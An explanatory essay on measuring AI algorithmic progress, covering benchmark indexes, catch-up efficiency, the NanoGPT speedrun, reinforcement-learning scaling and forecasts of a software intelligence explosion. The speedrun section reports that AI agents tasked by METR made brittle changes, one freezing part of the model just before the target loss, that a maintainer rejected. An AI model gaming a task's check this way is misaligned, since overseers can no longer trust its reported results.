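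The researchers acknowledged the problem and looked for more direct evidence. They grouped models by training compute and measured how fast capability rose within each group. If advances helped large runs more, capability should rise faster in the groups with more compute. It rose by 1.6 units a year near 10^23 FLOP, 0.3 near 10^24, between 0.2 and 0.4 near 2 × 10^25, and 1.2 above 3 × 10^26. These rates show no clear pattern, and the last figure comes from three models.

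A single capability score also depends on which benchmarks go into it. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the combined index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra set a record of 170 on math benchmarks alone, but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering. An advance that mostly improves math would therefore seem more important if the index included more math tests.

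*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds no statistically significant evidence that developers inflate the index by training for well-known benchmarks. Models scored about 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading companies report than on those they don't, compared with typical frontier progress of 0.55 units a year.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

When one company reaches a new level of ability, others usually reach it later with less compute. MIRI calls this catch-up progress and estimated it at 16x to 60x a year for 2023 to 2025. Frontier progress, by contrast, is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models at a given level of compute. It is harder to measure because it requires comparing against something that didn't happen, such as a developer in 2012 training a 2012 model with the compute of 2023.

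The MIRI estimate uses a score from the testing company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several score thresholds, a researcher listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them. The median slope across thresholds was 16x a year. An average weighted toward the better-documented thresholds was 57x, rounded to 60x in the summary.

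The individual slopes ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took this as a sign that the method is unreliable. He argued that the results came mostly from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a threshold used compute inefficiently, later models can easily reach it with less. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3, and it passed the same threshold with much less compute, even though the field had not made months of algorithmic progress in that week.

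The MIRI researcher reran the analysis without the two models and got 44x for the average and 16x for the median. Shah accepted that his claim about them was wrong, though he thought the drop from 57x to 44x was large given that a single model probably caused it. He still objected that developers of later models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks. He also objected that later models are more likely to reason at length before answering, which uses more compute per answer and isn't counted in training compute. But he agreed that 3x a year is too low for catch-up progress. Both forecast how much less compute it would take to match a particular DeepSeek model a year later, and their central estimates were close, at 20x and 13x.

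Two Alibaba models show some of what catch-up involves. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it, and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train. The newer model is a mixture-of-experts model that reasons before answering, while the older one is dense and does not. The newer model also costs more to run because it writes many more tokens per answer. Before post-training, the two were about equally good, so the saving in training compute doesn't come only from reasoning. Part of it probably comes from the mixture-of-experts design, which was first used in language models in 2017.

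Catch-up estimates are weak evidence of whether old techniques hold their value in the largest runs. Like the AlexNet study, they measure how the budget needed to reach a fixed level of ability shrinks. They also count anything that helps developers catch up, including text written by the leading models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled, while the MIRI analysis includes them because developers will keep using existing models to train new ones. The choice made little difference in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where including distilled models changed the estimate from 6x to 5x a year.

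### Rebuilding GPT-2

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by retraining an old model with current methods. GPT-2's original training run took a week on Google's TPUs. In nanochat, Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2 with three hours of training on eight H100 chips, at about 1/600 of the original cost.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, not on loss. GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nanochat on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Training on educational text should help a good deal on such tests but less on predicting the kind of pages GPT-2 learned from, so the 600x figure might be smaller if the models were compared on loss.

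In Byrnes's tentative split of the 600x, only the 6x for cheaper hardware has a clear basis, an Epoch AI estimate that computation per dollar grows by 30 percent a year. The other factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, though data has a larger share than the model recipe, as in Patel and Han's experiment.

The NanoGPT speedrun holds the data source fixed. Entrants train on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, using eight H100 chips, and the clock stops when the loss on a held-out sample reaches 3.28. They may change the architecture, the optimizer, the settings and the code. METR studied the first 82 records to estimate how much human labor the improvements took.

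For the early records, entrants mostly imported or adapted other people's techniques, and each 1 percent improvement cost about $200 in labor. From the 19th record on, most improvements were original and cost about $2,500 per 1 percent, or 16 hours at $150 an hour. METR bases these estimates on interviews with two leading contributors and on an AI model's estimates of the work behind each change, and it calls them highly uncertain. The estimates also exclude the work of inventing the imported techniques.

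METR puts the reduction in training time since the 19th record at 57 percent, a 2.3x speedup. The total speedup is 33x, so the first 18 records must have contributed about 14x. Most of the gain therefore came from adding known methods to an old baseline, at perhaps a fifth of the $250,000 total labor cost. Some of those methods were years old, which supports the view that old gains accumulate, at least in a small model. But the baseline was a plain reproduction of GPT-2 that nobody had optimized for speed, and a better-tuned one would have left less to gain.

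The later improvements were small, none worth more than 8 percent, but they did not become noticeably more expensive as training time fell from about three minutes to one and a half. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed.

A fixed contest also encourages changes that work only in that contest. METR gave AI agents up to $10,000 each in computing and model fees to improve on the 78th record of 85.56 seconds. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise when METR repeated their runs. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. The contest's maintainer rejected some of their changes as brittle, such as one that froze part of the model just before it reached the target loss. The maintainer described much of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said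 it would be less useful in other models.

Other results do carry over. The Muon optimizer, for example, began in the speedrun, and DeepSeek later used it to train V4. Researchers can't tell in advance from a speedrun record whether an improvement will carry over.

### Removing old techniques from a current recipe

None of these measurements directly tests whether an old technique still helps a current model. Gundlach and colleagues came closest with their "retro" Transformer, but they trained it only at small sizes and didn't separately measure how each component's value changed with scale.

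A better test would start from a current recipe and name an older replacement for each technique in question. Researchers might replace

- mixture of experts with a dense model
- Muon with AdamW
- rotary position signals with sine waves
- SwiGLU with GeLU
- RMSNorm before each block with layer normalization after it.

Five techniques, each present or absent, give 32 combinations. The researchers could train all 32 at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP, trying ten sets of learning rate and other settings for each. At 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP they could train only 12: the current recipe, the fully reverted one, the current recipe with each technique removed in turn, and the reverted recipe with each technique added in turn. With ten sets of settings at 10^21 and three at 10^22, the whole experiment would take about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5 percent of the compute for DeepSeek's larger V4 model.

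Every version of the recipe needs its own tuning, including the unmodified one, or the reverted versions would get an unfair advantage. Some techniques are also useful because they allow settings that would otherwise make training fail, so researchers should count the failed runs as well as report the best successful one.

To convert the results into compute gains, researchers would fit a curve of loss against compute for the current recipe and find how little compute it needs to match each modified version. Suppose the curve's exponent is 0.10. If removing a technique raises the reducible loss by 3 percent, the technique provides a compute gain of 1.03^(1/0.10), or 1.34x. If the loss increases by 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent at the four budgets, from smallest to largest, the gain grows with scale from 1.22x to 1.63x. The gain would stay constant if the increase were 3 percent at every budget, and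 would fade if the increase shrank with scale.

Testing each technique in both the old and current recipes would help explain the result. If rotary position signals improve the old recipe but the current one does just as well without them, something newer now provides the same benefit. If they don't improve the old recipe but removing them makes the current one much worse, newer parts have come to depend on them. An ablation of the current recipe alone can't distinguish a technique that was never useful from one that others have made redundant.

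All versions should train on the same text with the same tokenizer. The researchers should report loss per character on several kinds of held-out text and scores on tests chosen beforehand. They should also report training time and memory as well as FLOP, because FlashAttention would show no benefit if only FLOP were counted. Before the runs at 10^22 FLOP, they should publish predictions of the results based on the three smaller budgets. The experiment would still cover only pretraining, and two models with the same loss might respond differently to reinforcement learning.

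## Whether pretraining advances still matter when gains come from reinforcement learning

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, introduced in 2024, to reason at length before answering. The model scored far higher on math and science tests than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, although it had probably taken less than 20 percent more compute to train. If gains now come from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, older advances that reduce the compute needed for pretraining might matter less, but they could also matter more because reinforcement learning can only start from what the pretrained model can already do.

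### Learning from checked attempts

Given a math problem with a known answer, the model writes several solutions, say eight, choosing its words partly at random so that the attempts differ. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (For a coding task, it would run tests.) The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

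GRPO, a widely used method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of rewards)

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed.

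A model that solves a problem with probability p gets a useful mixture from N attempts with probability

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Knapsack RL* that when a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, it needs about 100 attempts on average to get both a success and a failure. If attempts are made in groups of eight, a pretraining advance that raises the model's chance from 0.1 to 1 percent raises the share of useful groups, those with both a success and a failure, from 0.8 to 7.7 percent. Raising the chance from 30 to 40 percent increases that share only from 94 to 98 percent. So better pretraining helps this kind of reinforcement learning most on problems the model can barely solve.

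Early in one training run that Li and colleagues examined, the model failed every attempt at up to about 95 percent of the problems. They gave hard problems more attempts (93, for example) and easy ones fewer. Dividing the attempts equally would have taken about twice as much compute to get similar results. But more attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving a problem.

### When the model never succeeds

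*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a training run whose reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model.

A more sophisticated reinforcement learning method may not rescue a run in which the model never earns a reward. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested four methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The task was to find the path from the center to a given endpoint of a star-shaped network with ten arms of ten points each. All four methods scored zero, including three that go beyond plain reinforcement learning by crediting individual steps, rewarding progress or encouraging varied attempts.

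Adding an equal number of easier puzzles, with five arms of five points each, let the model learn the harder task with no change to the algorithm. But the easier puzzles had to teach the right skill. When they had only two arms, the model learned to explore two arms and then guess, and when the arms had only two points, it learned to look up the answer directly.

So a developer can sometimes get past the barrier without more pretraining, provided the model can solve some of the easier problems. *CoScale-RL* (2026) instead collects worked solutions to problems the model can't solve, trains the model to imitate them, and then uses reinforcement learning on those problems.

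DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning models on V3, a strong pretrained model. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that if the right answer is among a model's 15 most likely guesses, reinforcement learning can make it the top guess. V3's ability to include the right answer among its likely guesses may have come partly from its data, since DeepSeek acknowledged that its web text could have included other models' outputs. Even if reinforcement learning needs a good base model, architectures and optimizers don't deserve all the credit for that model's quality.

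### How pretraining quality carries through

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the connection between pretraining and reinforcement learning in chess, where they could feasibly vary both. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles.

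Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as that amount grew, so further training did not wash out the difference. The researchers summarize their results as

R = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C − 20)

R is the share of puzzles solved on the first try, L is the pretraining loss, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. The score f(L) rises as the loss falls. The slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. It rises mainly with T, the number of pretraining tokens, and more weakly with N, the number of parameters.

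A smaller test on language showed the same pattern. It compared 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Versions with more pretraining got better results and improved faster.

This suggests that an old architecture that lowers loss will still help after reinforcement learning. But the chess models all had the same architecture, so the study didn't test that directly. If a better optimizer reached the same loss with half the tokens, then by the formula f(L) wouldn't change but g might fall, because the model would have seen fewer games. But the slope may depend on what the model has learned from the games, in which case it wouldn't fall. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

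The best share of compute to devote to reinforcement learning rose as the total budget grew, from 5 to 32 percent for the 20-million-parameter model. Starting reinforcement learning too early, from a weakly pretrained model, gave limited gains. Extra pretraining was also often the better use of compute when success meant solving a puzzle at least once in 16 tries.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or mostly makes a model choose more reliably among answers it could already produce. Shen and colleagues found evidence of both. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move with a probability below 5 percent into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. To the extent that reinforcement learning only selects among answers the model could already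 produce, pretraining limits what it can achieve.

### What reasoning training was worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, estimates how many times as much pretraining compute a model would need to match the gain from reasoning training. Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted an S-shaped curve of test scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1, then divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The result was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Other tests and a comparison of two Claude models gave broadly similar results, with a central estimate of about 10x and a range of 1x to 100x.

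In the Claude models, reasoning training and longer thinking seemed to contribute about equally. If the two factors multiply to 10x, each is worth about 3.2x. This split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Ho and Berg consider plausible but can't confirm. Extended thinking also made Claude's output 10 to 20 times longer, and a count of training compute leaves out the extra compute this requires. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement.

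Epoch AI described reasoning as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. That fits the 2024 statistical study's estimate of 9.6x for the Transformer but is far below the 352x from Gundlach and colleagues.

The 10x gain is measured relative to GPT-4o, so it excludes gains from the techniques that made GPT-4o itself efficient. If the factor were the same for every base model, a pretraining advance that gave a 2x gain would still give 2x after reasoning training. Ho and Berg had too few pairs of models to determine whether the factor changes with scale.

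Later estimates don't isolate reasoning training. Ho's guess for Epoch AI of 10x a year combines post-training with everything else, and he says there is too little public data on post-training compute for a reliable trend. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that its combined capability score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterward. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but the timing is weak evidence of how much they contributed.

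### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

In pretraining, loss falls along a power law, and a worse method can usually catch up with enough extra compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning fits an S-shaped curve better:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems, and R₀ is its starting value. A is the ceiling that R approaches with unlimited reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute at which R has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply R rises.

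In an invented example, two methods both start at 0.20 and have B = 1.5. Method X has a ceiling of 0.52 and reaches its halfway point after 1,000 GPU-hours. Method Y has a ceiling of 0.61 but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to reach its halfway point.

| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

A developer who stopped at 1,000 hours would choose the wrong method. The compute-equivalent gain also can't be calculated here, because no amount of compute gets method X to 0.55.

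Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this kind in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model. Allowing longer answers or using larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. PipelineRL, which keeps chips busy by updating the model while it is still writing its attempts, mainly helped the model reach a similar ceiling sooner. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours also closely predicted progress over the next 50,000.

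Low-precision arithmetic, an older technique, makes training and generation more efficient, but small numerical differences between the software that writes the attempts and the software that learns from them can disrupt reinforcement learning. One fix, using higher precision in the final layer, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. As in the pretraining ablations, this improvement overlapped with others. In the complete recipe, the fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped a larger one.

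The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token. It beat the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its performance ceiling was much higher. So at this size, more reinforcement learning couldn't make up for a weaker base model. The comparison can't show which pretraining advance explains the difference, because the two models differ in size, architecture and training.

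The ceilings are estimates for a particular model and set of training problems. Three repeated runs gave an error margin of 0.02, and most of Shen and colleagues' chess runs were too short to estimate a ceiling from.

### Policy gradients and tree search

GRPO descends from REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Both belong to a family called policy gradient methods, which change a model's parameters in the direction

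Σ (rᵢ − b)·∇ log π(yᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt yᵢ, π(yᵢ) is the model's probability of producing that attempt, and b is a baseline. The symbol ∇ indicates the direction to move the parameters to make the attempt more likely. PPO, from 2017, limits the size of each update and usually trains a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

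Recent variants differ mainly in how they handle attempts generated by a slightly outdated copy of the model. DAPO (2025) stops learning from a token once its probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction, while CISPO (2025) keeps learning from the token but caps its weight. CISPO combines the plain policy gradient with a weight-capping method from a 2008 statistics paper, so it is closer to REINFORCE than some older methods are.

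In their first comparison, Khatri and colleagues found a much higher ceiling with CISPO than with DAPO. Within their complete recipe, the ceilings were similar, but the scaling exponent B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO. If the ceilings are equal, the factor by which CISPO reduces the compute needed grows as C^(1 − 1.77/2.01), or by about a third with every tenfold increase in compute. Those runs used only 16,000 GPU-hours, so applying this to a frontier model would be an extrapolation.

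Older methods can also improve with scale outside language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents in two video games using A2C, a policy gradient method from 2016. Scaled up to 10^19 FLOP, A2C set a record of 54.0 percent in one of the games, Craftax. But the best model size in Craftax didn't always grow with compute, and the researchers argue that scaling laws won't exist for every environment.

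Tree search had a harder time in early reasoning models. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. The program repeatedly follows a promising branch, adds a step, estimates the outcome and updates its estimates along the path. When it chooses a branch, it adds a bonus to the estimated value:

bonus = c·P·√(visits to all branches) / (1 + visits to this branch)

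P is the probability the model assigns to that step, and c sets how much the search explores. The bonus shrinks each time the search returns to the same branch.

DeepSeek tried using search to improve its model while developing R1, but gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts a central problem, which was that the value model used to judge unfinished solutions is hard to train. Without a good one, a model can't keep improving itself through search. Text also offers far more choices at each step than a board game, with about 128,000 possible tokens for DeepSeek's V3 compared with at most 361 moves in Go.

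Researchers have since used tree search for narrower purposes. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes systems that use it to explore alternatives while answering or to produce solutions for later training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, among the systems that adapted tree search.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is still unproven as a way to train language models. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) acknowledges that it can bring only modest gains over GRPO-style methods. One reason may be that MCTS counts two sentences expressing the same idea as separate branches, which wastes search effort. The paper's variant shares counts between related branches, and it beat earlier tree-search methods on math and search tasks.

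Some reasoning models also write out their search as text instead of using a separate search program. Shen and colleagues trained chess models on examples made by arranging possible continuations into a tree and writing out its branches in order. Reinforcement learning led the models to consider more alternatives but hardly made them look further ahead.

### Does this training depend on scale?

Forethought thinks it fairly likely that the benefit of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks grows strongly with scale. A model has to succeed often enough for training to reinforce the successes, and small models seem to produce too few kinds of behavior and to stop improving much earlier. But Forethought calls the question "deeply uncertain" and says no study clearly shows how compute-equivalent gain depends on training compute.

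The available evidence supports these reasons better than it supports the conclusion. A model's success rate depends on its ability, which doesn't come from compute alone. Better training text or distillation can give a small model skills that once required a larger one. Prakash and Buvanesh's model went from no successes to solving the task without any further pretraining. If reinforcement learning requires a certain level of ability, every pretraining advance that still works reduces the compute a model needs before reinforcement learning becomes useful.

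A larger improvement in test scores doesn't necessarily mean a larger compute-equivalent gain. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a small model's score from 20 to 30 percent and a large model's from 50 to 70 percent. If ten times as much pretraining compute would have matched each increase, the compute-equivalent gain is 10x for both models.

Forethought explains that a clean experiment would be difficult because the main benefit may be on problems unlike those used in training, where there's no agreed way to measure it, and because the result also depends on many choices made during earlier stages. A narrower test could apply the same reinforcement learning recipe to models pretrained with different budgets, then estimate how much extra pretraining alone would match each result. The chess study comes closest to this test, and its shift toward reinforcement learning at larger budgets somewhat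 supports Forethought's view.

Some older advances probably become more valuable as developers do more reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute, and note that OpenAI used over ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. Much of this compute goes into generating attempts at problems, one token at a time, which multi-query attention and similar methods make more efficient.

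## What the answer changes in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters usually combine all past algorithmic advances, such as the Transformer, RMSNorm and multi-query attention, into a single quantity, A, and assume that it only grows. Cunningham and colleagues define A as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so A doubles when that compute halves. This works well if old advances keep a constant value, but if their value changes with scale, A also depends on how much compute developers have, and a forecast can be badly wrong when compute stops growing.

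### Past advances as a stock

A common starting point is the growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^φ

Here R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much the rate of discovery rises with effort, and it is below 1 if teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if old ideas help researchers find new ones, and negative if the easy ideas have run out.

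Dividing by A gives a growth rate of c·R^λ·A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, growth slows as A rises unless R also rises. In this sense new ideas become harder to find, and steady progress takes more and more research. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this in industries from farming to semiconductors. Tadepalli points out that AI researchers can find each idea only once and have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from web data.

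In a hypothetical case, λ is 1, φ is 0, and research effort triples every year. A then also triples every year, so it is 243 times as large after five years. If research effort had stayed at its initial level, A would have grown by the same absolute amount each year and been 6.5 times as large after five years.

The equation has no way for an advance to stop working. A forecaster can allow for that by subtracting a loss:

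dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^φ − δA

If new discoveries triple efficiency each year and nothing is lost, efficiency grows 243x in five years. If 20 percent of efficiency is lost each year, the net gain is 2.4x a year, or about 80x in five years.

The loss term does not affect a forecast that extends a measured trend, because the trend already reflects any losses. It matters when conditions change. If all research stopped, A would stay constant without a loss term, but a 20 percent annual loss would reduce it to a third of its value within five years.

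That decline is hard to believe if compute has also stopped growing. A method that works in this year's model will work in the same model next year. Methods stop working because models get larger, or because developers change the data, the chips or other parts of the training setup. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who study the economics of AI research, note that algorithms suited to GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4, but that this kind of loss doesn't enter the calculation when training compute is fixed.

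It therefore makes more sense to tie the change to compute than to the calendar:

growth of A = growth from new discoveries + s × growth of compute

All three growth rates are logarithmic, and s is the percentage change in the value of existing methods when compute rises by 1 percent. If gains are the same at every scale, s is zero; it is negative if they shrink with scale and positive if they grow. For the Transformer measured against the LSTM, the exponents fitted by Gundlach and colleagues imply that s is about 0.39.

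When compute stops growing, the last term disappears. With researchers still making discoveries at the same pace, A would then grow faster than before if s had been negative, and more slowly if s had been positive. So the view that many advances fail to carry over and the view that a few grow with scale both reject a constant multiplier, but they imply opposite effects from a freeze in compute.

### Holding compute fixed

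Forethought used the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues to compare growing and fixed compute. With the historical growth in compute, training efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, or about 3.5x a year. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, or about 1.9x a year.

The yearly rates depend on the starting date. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, converts a total of about the same size into 2.23x a year, which implies a period of about twelve years. But regardless of the starting date, the gain at fixed compute is about half the other gain on a log scale. Both totals depend on the same long extrapolation from tiny models, and Gundlach and colleagues have since lowered their estimates.

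A developer with a constant 10^23 FLOP throughout the period, roughly the budget behind the 21,400x figure, would have got that entire gain without any growth in compute. Most of it would have come in one jump with the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and a smaller jump would have come from the Chinchilla correction, with little progress in between. The comparison therefore doesn't show that progress halves whenever compute stops growing.

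If compute budgets stayed at today's level, existing algorithmic advances would keep their current value, and further progress would depend on new discoveries. The freeze itself wouldn't bring back the slow progress measured at 10^18 FLOP.

Many forecasts assume smooth exponential gains at any level of compute. Gundlach and colleagues criticize this assumption and expect long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture. A forecaster who accepts their account should put a wide range around any estimate of progress with fixed compute, because the outcome would depend heavily on whether another change as large as the Transformer arrived.

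### When AI systems do the research

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research, improve their own software, and so become better or more numerous researchers, all without more chips. In the simplest case, research effort R is proportional to A. The growth equation then becomes

dA/dt = constant × A^(λ+φ)

Progress accelerates if λ + φ is greater than 1. When φ is below 1, this is equivalent to the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), being greater than 1. When growth is steady, the return equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort, so forecasters can estimate it from historical data.

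Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which gives a return of exactly 1. They then calculate that AI must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for each point that models gain on Epoch AI's capability index. They roughly estimate that the actual figure since coding agents arrived is 9 percent, though they think it has been rising.

This threshold changes with the scale at which algorithmic progress is measured. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the findings of Gundlach and colleagues as progress of 2.5x a year at frontier scale and 1.5x at small scale. Replacing 3x with 2.5x in their formula lowers the return to 0.83 and raises the threshold to 18 percent. With 1.5x, the return is 0.37 and the threshold is about 42 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula also assumes that better algorithms raise capability just as extra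 compute does, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails if algorithmic gains depend on scale.

Ho describes two corrections to earlier estimates of the return, one that raises it and one that lowers it. Those estimates assumed that efficiency grew 3x a year, while his own guess is 10x. He thinks the higher figure would raise the return several-fold, although scaling it by the ratio of the log growth rates (ln 10/ln 3 ≈ 2.1) only about doubles it. But the estimates also counted gains from training larger models as the result of research effort. If compute growth caused much of the past progress, extra researchers would achieve less without it. On balance, Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before, but doesn't rule it out.

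The compute bottleneck may be weaker for some kinds of progress. Ho suggests that automated researchers might make rapid gains by building better environments for reinforcement learning, without more training compute. If better data explains most past progress, as Millidge argues, then evidence about Transformers and LSTMs is of little use for predicting how far automated researchers could get with a fixed stock of chips. But Ho adds that better data might also help more at larger scale.

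As AI systems take over more research tasks in Tadepalli's model, the remaining human tasks also hold back the whole process. In the long run, research capacity grows only as fast as the slower of two rates, the growth of effective compute available for AI researchers and the easing of the human bottleneck as the share of human tasks shrinks.

Scale dependence could also make an explosion larger. Forethought imagines that different sets of possible algorithms become useful at different amounts of compute. An idea that is useless at 10^24 FLOP might be very valuable at 10^27, and another set might become useful at 10^32. If developers built the hardware first and automated research afterward, the automated researchers could find many valuable ideas that nobody had been able to test. A later discovery might also give a larger gain because developers would have more compute. In Forethought's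 example, a method that gives a 3x gain today could give 100x with much more compute.

The evidence for these unexplored gains is much weaker than the evidence that the Transformer improved with scale. Forethought relies partly on analogies, such as one to the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do things no other primate's brain can. Future algorithms may differ from past ones, which is a good reason for uncertainty, but the gains still to be found could as easily be small.

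### Experiments near the frontier

AI researchers need compute for experiments as well as for final training runs. If they can't replace experiments with more thinking, a fixed stock of chips limits how fast even a huge number of AI researchers can make progress. Economists often describe such limits with this formula:

Y = (½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, L is cognitive labor and K is research compute, all measured relative to today. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, the pace can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however large L becomes. A ρ of −0.4, which economists have estimated for labor and capital in American manufacturing, gives a limit of about 6 times today's pace. A ρ of −0.2 gives a limit of 32 times, and at zero there is no limit.

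In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that factory estimates apply to AI research. Those estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital changed by perhaps a factor of two, and they cover adding workers but not making workers smarter or faster. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labor can replace compute in AI research, using data on wages, staff and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their measure was the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). The two inputs can replace each other fairly easily when the elasticity is above 1, but a shortage of either becomes a bottleneck when it is below 1.

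They got opposite answers from two versions of the model. When they counted total research compute, the elasticity was 2.58. In the other version, they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model:

number of near-frontier experiments ∝ research compute / frontier training compute

Suppose a company has 10^27 FLOP for research and its largest model takes 10^26 to train. It can run ten full-size experiments, or 1,000 at a hundredth of that size. If the largest model's compute grows tenfold but the research budget stays the same, both numbers fall by a factor of ten. The version of the estimate that accounts for this gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model behind the estimate doesn't allow an elasticity below zero, but the result is within statistical error of zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor without extra experiments produces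 no additional progress.

Whitfill and Wu prefer the frontier version, but their data can't support much confidence in it. They took the ratio of research to training compute from a report about OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company and year, which amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the limited evidence points against a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier models, but that nobody knows whether they need to.

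Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster over the past ten years than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments have been possible. If those experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. He adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments at a given level of capability, so a company can run more of them on the same chips.

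One commenter answered that a single company may have kept its supply of large experiments even if the world as a whole didn't. A company that used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each at 0.1 percent of the model's size. Davidson thought companies had scaled up their largest runs faster than their total compute, but he wasn't confident.

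Scale dependence further weakens the historical argument. Old advances can keep raising measured efficiency as budgets grow, so a steady trend in A doesn't establish the steady discovery rate that Davidson's reply depends on.

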